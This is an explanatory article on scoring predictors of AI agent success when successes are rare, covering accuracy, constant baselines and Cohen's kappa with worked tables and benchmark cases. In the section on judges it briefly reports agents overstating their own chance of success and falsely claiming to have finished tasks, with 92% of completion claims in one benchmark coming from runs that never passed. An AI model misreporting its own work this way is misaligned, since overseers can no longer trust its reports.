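# Scoring predictions of AI agent success when success is rare: accuracy, Cohen's kappa, F1 and the predictor that always says "fail"

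## What is being predicted, and the table every score comes from

Predicting whether an AI agent succeeded at a task is a binary classification problem. A predictor labels each attempt "success" or "failure", and researchers compare the labels with trusted verdicts. When successes are rare, an all-fail predictor, which labels every attempt "failure", is right about most attempts without examining any of them or finding a single success. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, F1 and ROC-AUC can expose such a predictor, but each is misleading under some conditions. Accuracy, kappa and F1 are calculated from a single table of four counts, and ROC-AUC is calculated from a series of such tables.

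### Agents, runs and success labels

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) defines an agent as a language model together with its scaffold, the software through which the model acts. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, with its recorded steps; many papers call it a trajectory. *EarlyEval* (2026) represents a run as a sequence of events, each consisting of an action and the observation that followed it. When the agent halts, the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the results) assigns the run a success label, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The success rate, p, is the share of runs labeled 1.

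The source of the labels varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, a grader runs the project's tests on the agent's patch. On τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, the grader checks the state of a database after the conversation. For AgentRewardBench, experts labeled the web-agent runs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) uses labels from all three and treats them as reference standards, not as ground truth.

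Benchmark labels can be wrong in either direction. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, three or four of every 20 recorded successes would be wrong. The same paper cites an audit of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, which found that about one in six runs labelled as failures had been labelled wrongly. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two to four graduate students label each run independently. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the annotators settled the rest by discussion. A judge that disagrees with a label is therefore sometimes right, and when successes are rare, a few wrong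 labels can noticeably change its score.

### Four kinds of judge

Here, a judge is anything that predicts the success label, whether a language model, a person, a fixed rule or a trained classifier. These kinds of judge differ mostly in how much of the run they have access to.

A language model can read a finished run and judge whether it succeeded. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested such judges on 931 runs by four agents that operate Android phones. Their simplest judge received the task instruction, the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. Another saw only the last screenshot and a description of the elements on it, and a third worked mainly from text. Developers use such judges when there is no automatic check, and increasingly to provide rewards in training, where an agent can learn the wrong behavior from a wrong verdict.

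The agent can also assess itself. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, and had the same model write each patch and estimate its chance of being correct. Estimates made after the run averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, while 35% of its runs succeeded. The figures were 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state, with every action, its confidence from 0 to 100 that the whole run will eventually succeed. It uses the whole run because a long task usually allows several valid next steps, so whether a single step was correct has no clear answer.

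A task-only predictor uses no information from the run whose outcome it predicts. Krsteski and Meyer estimated the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks using features such as the length of the task text and a language model's token-by-token uncertainty over a written analysis of the task. They estimate that the features need about 25 times fewer tokens than running each task ten times. But such a predictor gives the same answer for every run of one agent on one task, so it cannot predict which of those runs will succeed.

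A monitor watches a run in progress and can raise an alarm before it ends. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares the finished record to an aircraft's black box and the monitor to a cockpit alarm. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for coding agents called FailFast. It is a small language model that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps and stops runs that look likely to fail. In *EarlyEval*, the predictor halts a run once it is confident enough, and its prediction replaces the true outcome in the benchmark's results.

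These kinds overlap. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before the run, when the model could read the code but not execute it, and at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Their self-assessing agent was therefore first a task-only predictor, then a monitor, and finally a reader of the finished work. Anyone comparing judges has to state which kind they mean, because a judge that has seen the patch is solving a different problem from one that has seen only the task.

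Many judges return a number, which becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a study of early warnings in dialogues and agent runs, at every turn a language model estimates the probability of failure. The first estimate at or above the threshold counts as a prediction of failure. If no estimate reaches it, the prediction is success.

Each run then contributes one verdict and one label. Some published figures count claims instead of runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* that 92% of agents' claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. Their software checks each claim and resumes the run when the claim is false, so a single failed run can contribute dozens of false claims. One model, MiniMax M3, averaged 58 claims per unsolved run. The 92% is good evidence that agents announce completion too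 early, but it is a share of claims and doesn't directly measure the share of runs.

### How rare success is

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, published in October 2026, gives agents up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. Across 15 models, 192 of 1,145 runs passed (16.8%). On OSWorld 2.0, a 2026 set of 108 long computer tasks, the best configuration completed 20.6%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Successes can be even rarer in sets for testing monitors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) had 64 successes in 660 runs.

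Success is rare partly because of how strictly the benchmark defines it. Li and colleagues also gave partial credit, and on the 30 tasks that required agents to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program, the average score was 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 under an all-or-nothing check. Many of the runs counted as failures had done much of the work, and when judging runs it is easy to mistake a nearly complete one for a complete one.

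Success rates depend on the agent at least as much as on the tasks. On the same 77 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 48.1% and GLM-5.3 solved 15.6%. The spread is wider in *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop software, where GPT-5.4 succeeded on 68.3% of tasks and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small open model, on 5.7%. A researcher who tests a judge on the small model's runs therefore has very few successes, whereas most of GPT-5.4's runs are successes. Success rates also vary between individual tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), six models each passed between 17% and 47% of their runs on a set of terminal tasks. Of the 90 tasks with results for all six models, 29 were never passed by any of them.

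Success has become common on many older benchmarks. When OSWorld first appeared, the best model completed 12.24% of its tasks; by July 2026, leading agents exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition. Dong and colleagues report that the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified each solved 76–80% of the tasks in April 2026. On runs like these, the trivial baseline is a predictor that always predicts success, rather than the all-fail predictor used when successes are rare.

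In some collections, about half the runs succeed. The success rate was 52.8% for the phone runs that Wang, Gu and colleagues collected, and the mean success rate in Krsteski and Meyer's collection was 53.9%. Because the rate depends on the collection, a reader needs to know it to interpret a judge's score on those runs.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose an agent has made 200 runs and 20 of them succeeded, so that p = 0.10. A judge gives a verdict on each. There are two possible verdicts and two possible labels, which makes four cells. For a judge that reads the runs with some skill, the counts might be these:

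| | Label: success | Label: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 15 correct successes | 20 false successes |
| Judge: failure | 5 missed successes | 160 correct failures |

A false success is a failed run that the judge calls a success, and a missed success is a successful run that the judge calls a failure. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix. Some authors put the labels in the rows and the verdicts in the columns, so it helps to check the headings before reading the numbers.

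Three rates follow directly from the cells:

- Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge calls successes: correct successes ÷ (correct successes + missed successes). Here it is 15/20, or 75%. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of failed runs that the judge calls failures: correct failures ÷ (correct failures + false successes). Here it is 160/180, or 89%.
- Precision is the share of the judge's success verdicts that are right: correct successes ÷ (correct successes + false successes). Here it is 15/35, or 43%.

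Recall uses only the left column of the table, and specificity only the right. Precision uses the top row, which includes both successful and failed runs. A judge can therefore recognise 89% of failures and still be wrong in most of its success verdicts. Failures are nine times as common as successes, so the 11% of failures that the judge mistakes for successes can outnumber the successes it correctly identifies.

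### Which class is positive

The definitions above treat success as the positive class, the outcome the judge is supposed to find. Wang, Gu and colleagues state this choice explicitly. A false success is therefore a false positive, and a missed success is a false negative.

Papers on monitors tend to make failure the positive class instead, because an alarm is meant to find failures. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, recall is the fraction of failing runs that the monitor catches, precision is the fraction of aborted runs that would have failed, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops. *When Evidence is Sparse* also codes failure as 1, whereas *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* codes a solved task as 1. *trajectory-judge* (2026) treats runs with faults, such as a call to the wrong tool, as the positive class and reports false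 alarms on clean runs.

The switch changes the published numbers without changing a single verdict. For the judge in the table:

| Rate | Success as positive class | Failure as positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 15/20 = 75% | 160/180 = 89% |
| Specificity | 160/180 = 89% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Precision | 15/35 = 43% | 160/165 = 97% |

If failure is the positive class instead of success, recall and specificity swap values. Precision becomes the share of failure verdicts that are right, and rises from 43% to 97%. F1 also changes because it combines precision and recall. Two papers could each report one of these precision figures for this judge and both be correct, but a reader who misses the choice of class could think they describe two very different judges. From here on, success is the positive class unless stated otherwise.

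### Four judges on the same 200 runs

The judge in the table, called Informative from here on, needs company, because a score is useful only if it separates a judge with some skill from one without any. Three other judges look at the same 200 runs:

| Judge | Correct successes | False successes | Missed successes | Correct failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-fail | 0 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Near-all-fail | 1 | 1 | 19 | 179 |
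| Informative | 15 | 20 | 5 | 160 |
| All-success | 20 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the correct and missed successes add up to 20 and the other two counts add up to 180, because the labels do not depend on the judge.

All-fail and All-success use no information about the runs. Near-all-fail predicts success only twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, which is roughly how a very strict judge, or one with a badly placed threshold, would behave. Real predictors can come close to All-success. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the run averaged 99% in the test by Kaddour and colleagues, so a threshold of 50% would turn almost all of them into success verdicts. Informative correctly predicts 15 of the 20 successes but makes 25 mistakes in all, five more than All-fail.

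## Score the constant answers first: why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of runs on which the judge's verdict matches the label: the correct successes plus the correct failures, divided by the number of runs. Successful runs make up a share p of the collection, and the judge gets a share of them right equal to its recall. Failed runs make up the other 1 − p, and there the share it gets right is its specificity. So

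accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

When p is 0.10, accuracy gives specificity nine times the weight of recall. Recognising nine more of every hundred successes therefore raises a judge's accuracy only as much as recognising one more of every hundred failures.

The all-fail predictor has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its accuracy is 1 − p. All-success has an accuracy of p. Both figures follow from the labels alone, before any judge has looked at a run. For the four judges on the 200 runs:

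| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-fail | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Near-all-fail | 5% | 99.4% | 90% |
| Informative | 75% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| All-success | 100% | 0% | 10% |

Anyone choosing by accuracy would reject Informative, the only one of the four that correctly predicts both most successes and most failures. This is the accuracy paradox, in which a model that has learned something about the cases can have lower accuracy than one that has learned nothing.

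### When a judge beats All-fail

The size of the gap has a simple form. Every failed run is either a correct failure or a false success, so with N runs All-fail's accuracy is (correct failures + false successes) ÷ N. Subtracting that from the judge's accuracy cancels the correct failures:

accuracy − (1 − p) = (correct successes − false successes) ÷ N

A judge therefore beats All-fail on accuracy only if more than half of its success verdicts are correct. Informative has 15 correct success verdicts and 20 false ones, so its accuracy is (20 − 15) ÷ 200, or 2.5 percentage points, lower than All-fail's (87.5% against 90%). Near-all-fail has one of each, so it ties with All-fail.

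Missed successes do not appear in the formula because All-fail misses every success anyway. Compared with All-fail, a judge gains one correct answer for each run it rightly calls a success and loses one for each run it wrongly calls a success. It therefore has higher accuracy than All-fail only if its precision is above 50%, however rare successes are. But if only 10% of runs succeed, Informative's precision of 43% is more than four times that of random picking. Of the 165 runs that it calls failures, only 3% succeeded. A researcher who rechecked only the 35 runs that it calls successes would find 15 of the 20 successes after reading less than a fifth of the runs, whereas All-fail doesn't help decide which runs to read.

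Beating All-fail on accuracy gets harder as successes get rarer. To do so, a judge with 75% recall can mistake at most 8.3% of failures for successes when p is 0.10, and at most 0.76% when p is 0.01. The possible gain also shrinks, since even a perfect judge's accuracy is only p higher than All-fail's.

Tuning a judge for accuracy can turn it into All-fail. Suppose the judge gives well-calibrated estimates of each run's chance of success. Predicting success then raises expected accuracy only if the estimate is above one half. On a hard benchmark, even the runs the judge correctly ranks as most promising may fall below one half. In that case, the threshold that maximizes expected accuracy is higher than every run's estimate, so the judge always predicts failure.

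The problem is older than machine learning. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued regular tornado forecasts for 18 regions. He made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which called for tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. His score was the percentage of forecasts that were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*), which was 96.6% overall. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out the same year that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored about 98%. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true and 72 did not, so he got 44 fewer forecasts right than if he had never predicted a tornado. His forecasts were still informative, because the odds of a tornado were roughly 45 times as high when he had forecast one as when he had not (odds ratio from *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by the Australian weather research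 centre CAWCR).

### Published scores for judges of robot runs

In a recent robotics case, published accuracies were very close to that of a constant answer. Robot researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, to decide whether a robot arm completed its task. In *FailBench* (2026), Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Five of the judges were built to detect robot failures. These five scored below their published results, so the researchers wanted to know whether their own test software was at fault.

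One of the five was RoboFAC-7B, which Ye, Lu and colleagues trained on videos of failed manipulation (*RoboFAC*, 2025). Its published accuracy on real-robot videos was 0.806. On the FailBench subset from the same source, its balanced accuracy was 0.53. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and any constant answer scores 0.50.

The published test had 960 failures and 244 successes, so All-fail scores 960/1,204, or 0.797. (The dataset has half as many real recordings of each kind, 480 failed and 122 successful, so each recording probably appears in two questions.) RoboFAC-7B's accuracy of 0.806 corresponds to 971 correct answers, 11 more than All-fail. By the formula above, it predicted success correctly 11 more times than it did incorrectly.

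That difference alone does not show how the model reached its score. It could have recognised 11 of the 244 successes and mistaken no failures for successes. It could also have recognised all 244 and mistaken 233 failures for successes, which would make it a fairly good judge with a specificity of 76%. Both give an accuracy of 0.806. Distinguishing them requires separate figures for recall and specificity, which Navasardyan and colleagues had measured on a balanced subset of 30 failures and 30 successes. RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" for 58 of the 60 recordings, including all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

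They then projected these two rates onto the published mix of classes. The calculation is the weighted average from the start of this section, with the measured rates held fixed and the shares of the published test put in as weights:

(960/1,204) × (30/30) + (244/1,204) × (2/30) = 0.797 + 0.014 = 0.811

The result is within half a percentage point of the reported 0.806. The projection could have missed, since a model that caught every failure and recognised half of the successes would have scored 0.899. It assumes that the model behaves the same way on the 60 recordings as on the full test, and the subset has only 30 successes and three of the six failure types. Recognising one more or one fewer of those 30 successes would move the projection by about 0.7 points. Still, the rest of FailBench supports the same reading. RoboFAC-7B caught all 30 failures in a source that contains only failures,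 and its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 on each of the 13 sources with both classes.

The training data may explain the habit. Ye and colleagues drew it from a simulated collection of 8,960 failed recordings and 1,160 successful ones, where "failure" is the right answer for 88.5% of recordings. If their simulated test had the same mix, All-fail would also score 88.5% there, compared with 91.3% for RoboFAC-7B and 65.2% for GPT-4o. All-fail would then match much of RoboFAC-7B's lead over GPT-4o without watching any videos.

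Navasardyan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a test from *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The test has 445 failures and 55 successes, so All-fail has an accuracy of 0.890. The paper reports 0.900 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model from which Zeng and colleagues made their specialised judge, ViFailback-8B. They write that the 16 existing models they compared "achieve high accuracy" at detecting failures, but nine of those models scored below All-fail.

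In this case, however, a score close to the constant's does not show that the model answered "failure" to everything. Qwen3-VL-8B got 450 answers right, five more than All-fail. It could have done so by recognising 5 of the 55 successes with no false success verdicts, or by recognising all 55 with 50 false ones, so its accuracy of 0.900 is a poor guide to its ability. FailBench has no recordings from this test, so Navasardyan and colleagues made no projection and call the comparison a check on the class mix, not a reproduction. Their other results suggest that the model can tell successes from failures. Its mean balanced accuracy was 0.675 across FailBench and reached 0.917 on the RoboFAC recordings.

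A score well above the constant is more informative, because it sets a minimum for recall. The correct successes must at least equal the number of answers by which the judge beats All-fail. Dividing that number by the number of successes gives the lowest recall compatible with the published accuracy:

| Test | Judge | Accuracy | All-fail | Correct answers relative to All-fail | Lowest possible recall |
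|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC, real robot | GPT-4o | 97.2% | 79.7% | +210 | 86% |
| RoboFAC, real robot | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% | 79.7% | +44 | 18% |
| RoboFAC, real robot | RoboFAC-7B | 80.6% | 79.7% | +11 | 5% |
| RoboFAC, real robot | Gemini-2.0 | 59.7% | 79.7% | −241 | 0% |
| ViFailback | ViFailback-8B | 98.2% | 89.0% | +46 | 84% |
| ViFailback | Qwen3-VL-32B | 93.6% | 89.0% | +23 | 42% |
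| ViFailback | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.0% | 89.0% | +5 | 9% |

GPT-4o must have recognised at least 210 of the 244 successes in the RoboFAC test. Ye and colleagues describe general models as scoring "slightly higher" than theirs on failure detection, but GPT-4o got 210 more answers right than All-fail, while RoboFAC-7B got only 11 more. RoboFAC-7B also scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they built it from. Gemini-2.0 is the hardest to assess because its accuracy of 59.7%, far below All-fail's, could come from recognising every success and about half of the failures, from recognising no successes at all, or from anything in between.

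ViFailback-8B clearly beat the constant answer on its own test, where it must have recognised at least 46 of the 55 successes. On FailBench, however, its mean balanced accuracy was 0.59, and Navasardyan and colleagues say that it and RoboFAC-7B answer "failure" almost regardless of the recording. A model that beats the constant answer on one dataset may therefore not beat it on another.

Guardian, another specialised judge, scored close to its published results in the check. It scored 0.741 on one source, against a published 0.77, and 0.850 on another, against 0.85. Both sources have almost equal numbers of failures and successes, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly the same. Navasardyan and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for the whole benchmark because plain accuracy would reward a model for guessing the more common answer in each source.

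### When successes are common

On an easy collection, where failures are rare, the constant answer to beat is All-success, whose accuracy is p. A judge's accuracy minus p equals (correct failures − missed successes) ÷ N, so the judge beats All-success only if more than half of its failure verdicts are right. A judge that finds most of the failures can therefore still lose to All-success, just as Informative loses to All-fail.

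*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) includes a task in which a model reads a problem and the reasoning so far, then judges whether the current step is correct. Most of the 7,032 steps are correct, so always answering "correct" gives high accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B, given labelled examples in its prompt, reached 84.85% accuracy but 69.07% balanced accuracy. The paper's proposed method raised these to 94.37% and 92.62%. Accuracy rose by less than 10 points and balanced accuracy by more than 23, because most of the improvement was on incorrect steps, which are rarer and so have little weight in accuracy.

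Accuracy is less misleading when the classes are about equal in size. On the phone runs that Wang, Gu and colleagues collected, always predicting success scores 52.8% and always predicting failure scores 47.2%, so a judge with 80% accuracy is clearly doing better than a constant answer. They also report balanced accuracy, but note that it is close to plain accuracy.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing language-model judges, however, says that heavily imbalanced reference sets are common in safety evaluations and that accuracy is therefore poorly suited to choosing a judge.

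### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy counts all errors equally. It is the right measure when a false success and a missed success do equal harm and the judge will face the same success rate in use as in testing. Under those conditions, the user wants the fewest errors of either kind, so All-fail, which makes 20 errors, is a better choice than Informative, which makes 25.

The choice can reverse when one kind of error is worse than the other. Compared with All-fail, Informative avoids 15 missed successes but adds 20 false ones, so it is the better choice if a missed success is more than a third worse than a false one. That may well be true for a researcher looking for the few runs in which an agent solved a very hard task. Someone who uses the verdicts as training rewards may care more about avoiding false successes, since they reward the agent for failing.

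A different success rate can also reverse the ranking. If Informative kept its recall of 75% and specificity of 89%, it would have higher accuracy than All-fail whenever more than 12.9% of runs succeed. At a success rate of 50%, Informative's accuracy would drop to 81.9% and All-fail's to 50%.

### What to print beside every accuracy

A simple fix is to count the successes and failures among the labels before scoring any judge, and work out p and 1 − p. Every accuracy should then appear with the number of runs, the success rate and both constant scores, the larger of which is the one to beat. For Informative, the line would read "accuracy 87.5% (200 runs; success rate 10%; all-fail 90%; all-success 10%)".

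The constants have to come from the same runs as the accuracy. If a researcher discards runs on which the judge gave no readable verdict, the success rate may change and the constants with it. Results for several agents need separate constants. The collections from the previous section show how much the meaning of a single figure varies:

| Runs | Success rate | All-fail | All-success | A judge with 85% accuracy, relative to the better constant |
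|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B on OpenComputer | 5.7% | 94.3% | 5.7% | 9.3 points below |
| Naagarajan and Streif's monitoring set | 9.7% | 90.3% | 9.7% | 5.3 points below |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, 15 models | 16.8% | 83.2% | 16.8% | 1.8 points above |
| GPT-5.4 on OpenComputer | 68.3% | 31.7% | 68.3% | 16.7 points above |
| Phone runs of Wang, Gu and colleagues | 52.8% | 47.2% | 52.8% | 32.2 points above |

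When All-fail is the better constant answer, multiplying the judge's accuracy advantage over it by the number of runs gives the judge's correct predictions of success minus its false ones. On the 1,145 runs of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, an advantage of 1.8 points is about 20 runs. The judge could have gained that advantage by recognising only about 20 of the 192 successes, with no false predictions of success.

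An accuracy below both constants may indicate a fault in the test. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 3.4% in the RoboFAC test, where All-success scores 20.3%. On a yes-or-no question, reversing all of the model's answers would raise its accuracy to 96.6%, so a fault in the test is a likelier explanation than poor judgment. The labels could be reversed, for example, or the scoring software might have been unable to read the answers.

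## Compute Cohen's kappa: how it gives a constant predictor zero

Cohen's kappa compares a judge's accuracy with the accuracy it would have if its verdicts had no connection to the labels. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the statistic in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two people who sort the same cases into categories. Here the judge is one rater and the success labels are the other:

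κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the same as accuracy. Expected agreement is the average accuracy the judge would have if someone shuffled its verdicts among the runs at random. A kappa of 1 means the judge and the labels always agree, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would on average after such a shuffle.

### Expected agreement comes from the totals

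These are Informative's counts with the row and column totals added:

| | Label: success | Label: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Judge: failure | 5 | 160 | 165 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Shuffling the verdicts leaves the totals unchanged. Since 10% of the runs succeeded, an average of 3.5 of the 35 success verdicts would land on successful runs. The other 90% failed, so 148.5 of the 165 failure verdicts would land on failed runs. That makes 152 correct verdicts out of 200, or 76%. With q for the share of runs that the judge calls successes,

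expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Informative gets 175 runs right, 23 more than the shuffle would. A perfect judge would get 48 more, so Informative's kappa is 23 ÷ 48, or 0.48. The same calculation for all four judges gives:

| Judge | Success verdicts | Accuracy | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-fail | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Near-all-fail | 2 | 90% | 89.2% | 0.07 |
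| Informative | 35 | 87.5% | 76% | 0.48 |
| All-success | 200 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Informative ranks first by a wide margin on kappa, though it ranked third on accuracy, behind two judges that together find at most one success. Near-all-fail scores slightly above zero because one of its two success verdicts was right, whereas two shuffled success verdicts would be right 0.2 times on average. This is thin evidence of skill, because its kappa would be −0.02 if its one correct success verdict had been wrong too.

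Making failure the positive class changes precision and recall, as the earlier tables showed, but it doesn't change kappa, because kappa's formula counts agreement on both classes in the same way.

Calculating kappa requires the number of success verdicts the judge gave, as well as its accuracy and the success rate. For example, RoboFAC-7B, the robot judge whose accuracy was barely above All-fail's, would have a kappa of 0.07 if it recognised only 11 of the 244 successes and made no false success verdicts, but 0.56 if it recognised all 244 and made 233 false ones. Projecting from the recall and specificity that Navasardyan and colleagues measured gives a kappa of about 0.10.

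### Why a constant answer scores zero

All-fail never predicts success, so q is 0 and its expected agreement is p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p. Its observed agreement is also 1 − p, so the numerator of kappa is 0. The denominator is 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is above zero as long as at least one run succeeded. Kappa is therefore 0 ÷ p = 0.

For All-success, q is 1, and observed and expected agreement both equal p. The denominator is 1 − p, so kappa is again 0 if at least one run failed. Neither result depends on the size of p. If one run in a thousand succeeds, All-fail has an accuracy of 99.9% and a kappa of 0.

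Judges that guess at random also score about zero. The top of the fraction can be rewritten as

observed − expected agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels one run in ten a success at random. It will pick about 10% of the successful runs and 10% of the failed ones, for a recall of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.90. These add up to 1, so kappa is 0, apart from random variation. The judge's accuracy would be about 82%, eight points below All-fail's, although neither uses any information about the runs.

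Kappa is undefined when the labels and the verdicts are all of one class. If all 200 runs fail and the judge calls all of them failures, observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. The judge made no mistakes, but because the test included no successful runs, we can't tell whether it would recognise one. A results table should therefore list kappa as "undefined" rather than 0 or 1.

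When every label is the same, kappa is 0 for any judge whose verdicts vary, however few mistakes it makes. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges that chose the better of two answers. One of their test sets was RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs. The standard software for loading it puts the better answer first in every pair, so the label never changes and every judge gets a kappa of exactly 0. After they randomised the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

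Anyone who calculates kappa separately for each task will run into the same problem on tasks that no agent ever passes.

### Negative values

Kappa can range from −1 to 1, and it is negative when recall and specificity add up to less than 1. A value just below zero is usually due to chance. For example, a judge that predicts success once in the 200 runs and is wrong has a kappa of −0.01, but that is no reason to think it is worse than All-fail.

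A clearly negative kappa suggests that someone has reversed the labels or the verdicts. When successes are rare, kappa stays far from −1 even if every verdict is reversed. Reversing all of Informative's verdicts lowers its accuracy to 12.5% and its kappa from 0.48 to −0.15. Kappa doesn't simply change sign, because the reversed judge calls 165 of 200 runs successes, which gives it an expected agreement of only 24%. A judge that was wrong about all 200 runs would have a kappa of −0.22.

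Kappa can also measure how well two judges agree with each other. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five vision-language models as judges of desktop agents, using accuracy to compare the models with the benchmarks' labels and kappa to compare them with one another. Agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are correct, because they can make the same mistakes. Two copies of Near-all-fail, for example, have a kappa of 1 with each other and 0.07 with the labels.

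### How far kappa falls below accuracy

Rearranging Cohen's formula gives the distance between the two scores:

accuracy − κ = (1 − accuracy) × expected agreement ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

When expected agreement is 50%, the gap between accuracy and kappa equals the judge's error rate, so an accuracy of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. For Informative, where expected agreement is 76%, the gap is 39.6 points, a little over three times the error rate.

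Norman and colleagues found this gap in all 21 of their judges. It averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. The RewardBench figure is about what the formula predicts from the judges' average error rate of 8.8% and an expected agreement close to one half, which results from randomising the order of the answers.

The 38.6-point gap on MT-Bench is harder to attribute to the correction for chance. People who labelled that set could prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie, and Norman and colleagues explain the gap by an expected agreement of about one third. With that expected agreement, an agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report values near 0.48, which would require an expected agreement of 71%. A likelier cause is that the two scores cover different comparisons. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called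 a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, so picking a winner in those pairs lowers a judge's kappa but not its agreement. The gap therefore probably overstates the effect of the correction on that set. On agent runs with few successes, the correction can produce a gap that large by itself, as it does for Informative.

### Three verifiers on runs by web agents

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges, which it calls verifiers, using kappa as the main measure. The runs came from Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, the internal set. Annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two annotators per run. The outcome label, used in the table below, records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A separate process label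 records how well the agent worked, without penalising it for obstacles outside its control, such as a login wall.

Two of the three judges were already in use. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the full list of actions. Rosset and colleagues built the third judge, the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then finds the screenshots relevant to each criterion and scores the run against the criteria.

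| Judge and model | Internal: accuracy | Internal: kappa | Browserbase: accuracy | Browserbase: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 67% | 0.31 | 48% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 70% | 0.43 | 74% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 72% | 0.44 | 64% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0.33 | 74% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.64 | 88% | 0.58 |

The published error rates imply that about 58% of the internal runs succeeded, but only about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs did. All-fail would therefore be about 84% accurate on the Browserbase set, more than either older judge with either model, yet those judges all have kappas above zero. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o had the lowest kappa. Its error rates are consistent with recognising 15 of the 17 successes and labelling 53 failures as successes, which is poor, but its verdicts still match the outcomes more often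 than chance would.

The Universal Verifier's accuracy is seven points higher on the Browserbase set than on the internal set, but its kappa is lower. Solving the kappa formula for expected agreement gives about 47% on the internal set and 71% on the Browserbase set, so more of its agreement on the Browserbase set would be expected by chance.

Rosset and colleagues ran the older judges on GPT-5.2, the model their own Universal Verifier uses, to test whether the model explained the difference. Three of the four kappas rose, and WebVoyager's on the Browserbase set almost tripled. WebJudge's kappa on the internal set fell from 0.44 to 0.33, because the new model made it stricter and it missed many more successes in a set where most runs had succeeded. None of the four came close to the Universal Verifier's kappas, which supports the claim that the verifier's design matters. The support is weaker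 for the process labels, because on the Browserbase set the Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.43 and WebVoyager's with GPT-5.2 was 0.40.

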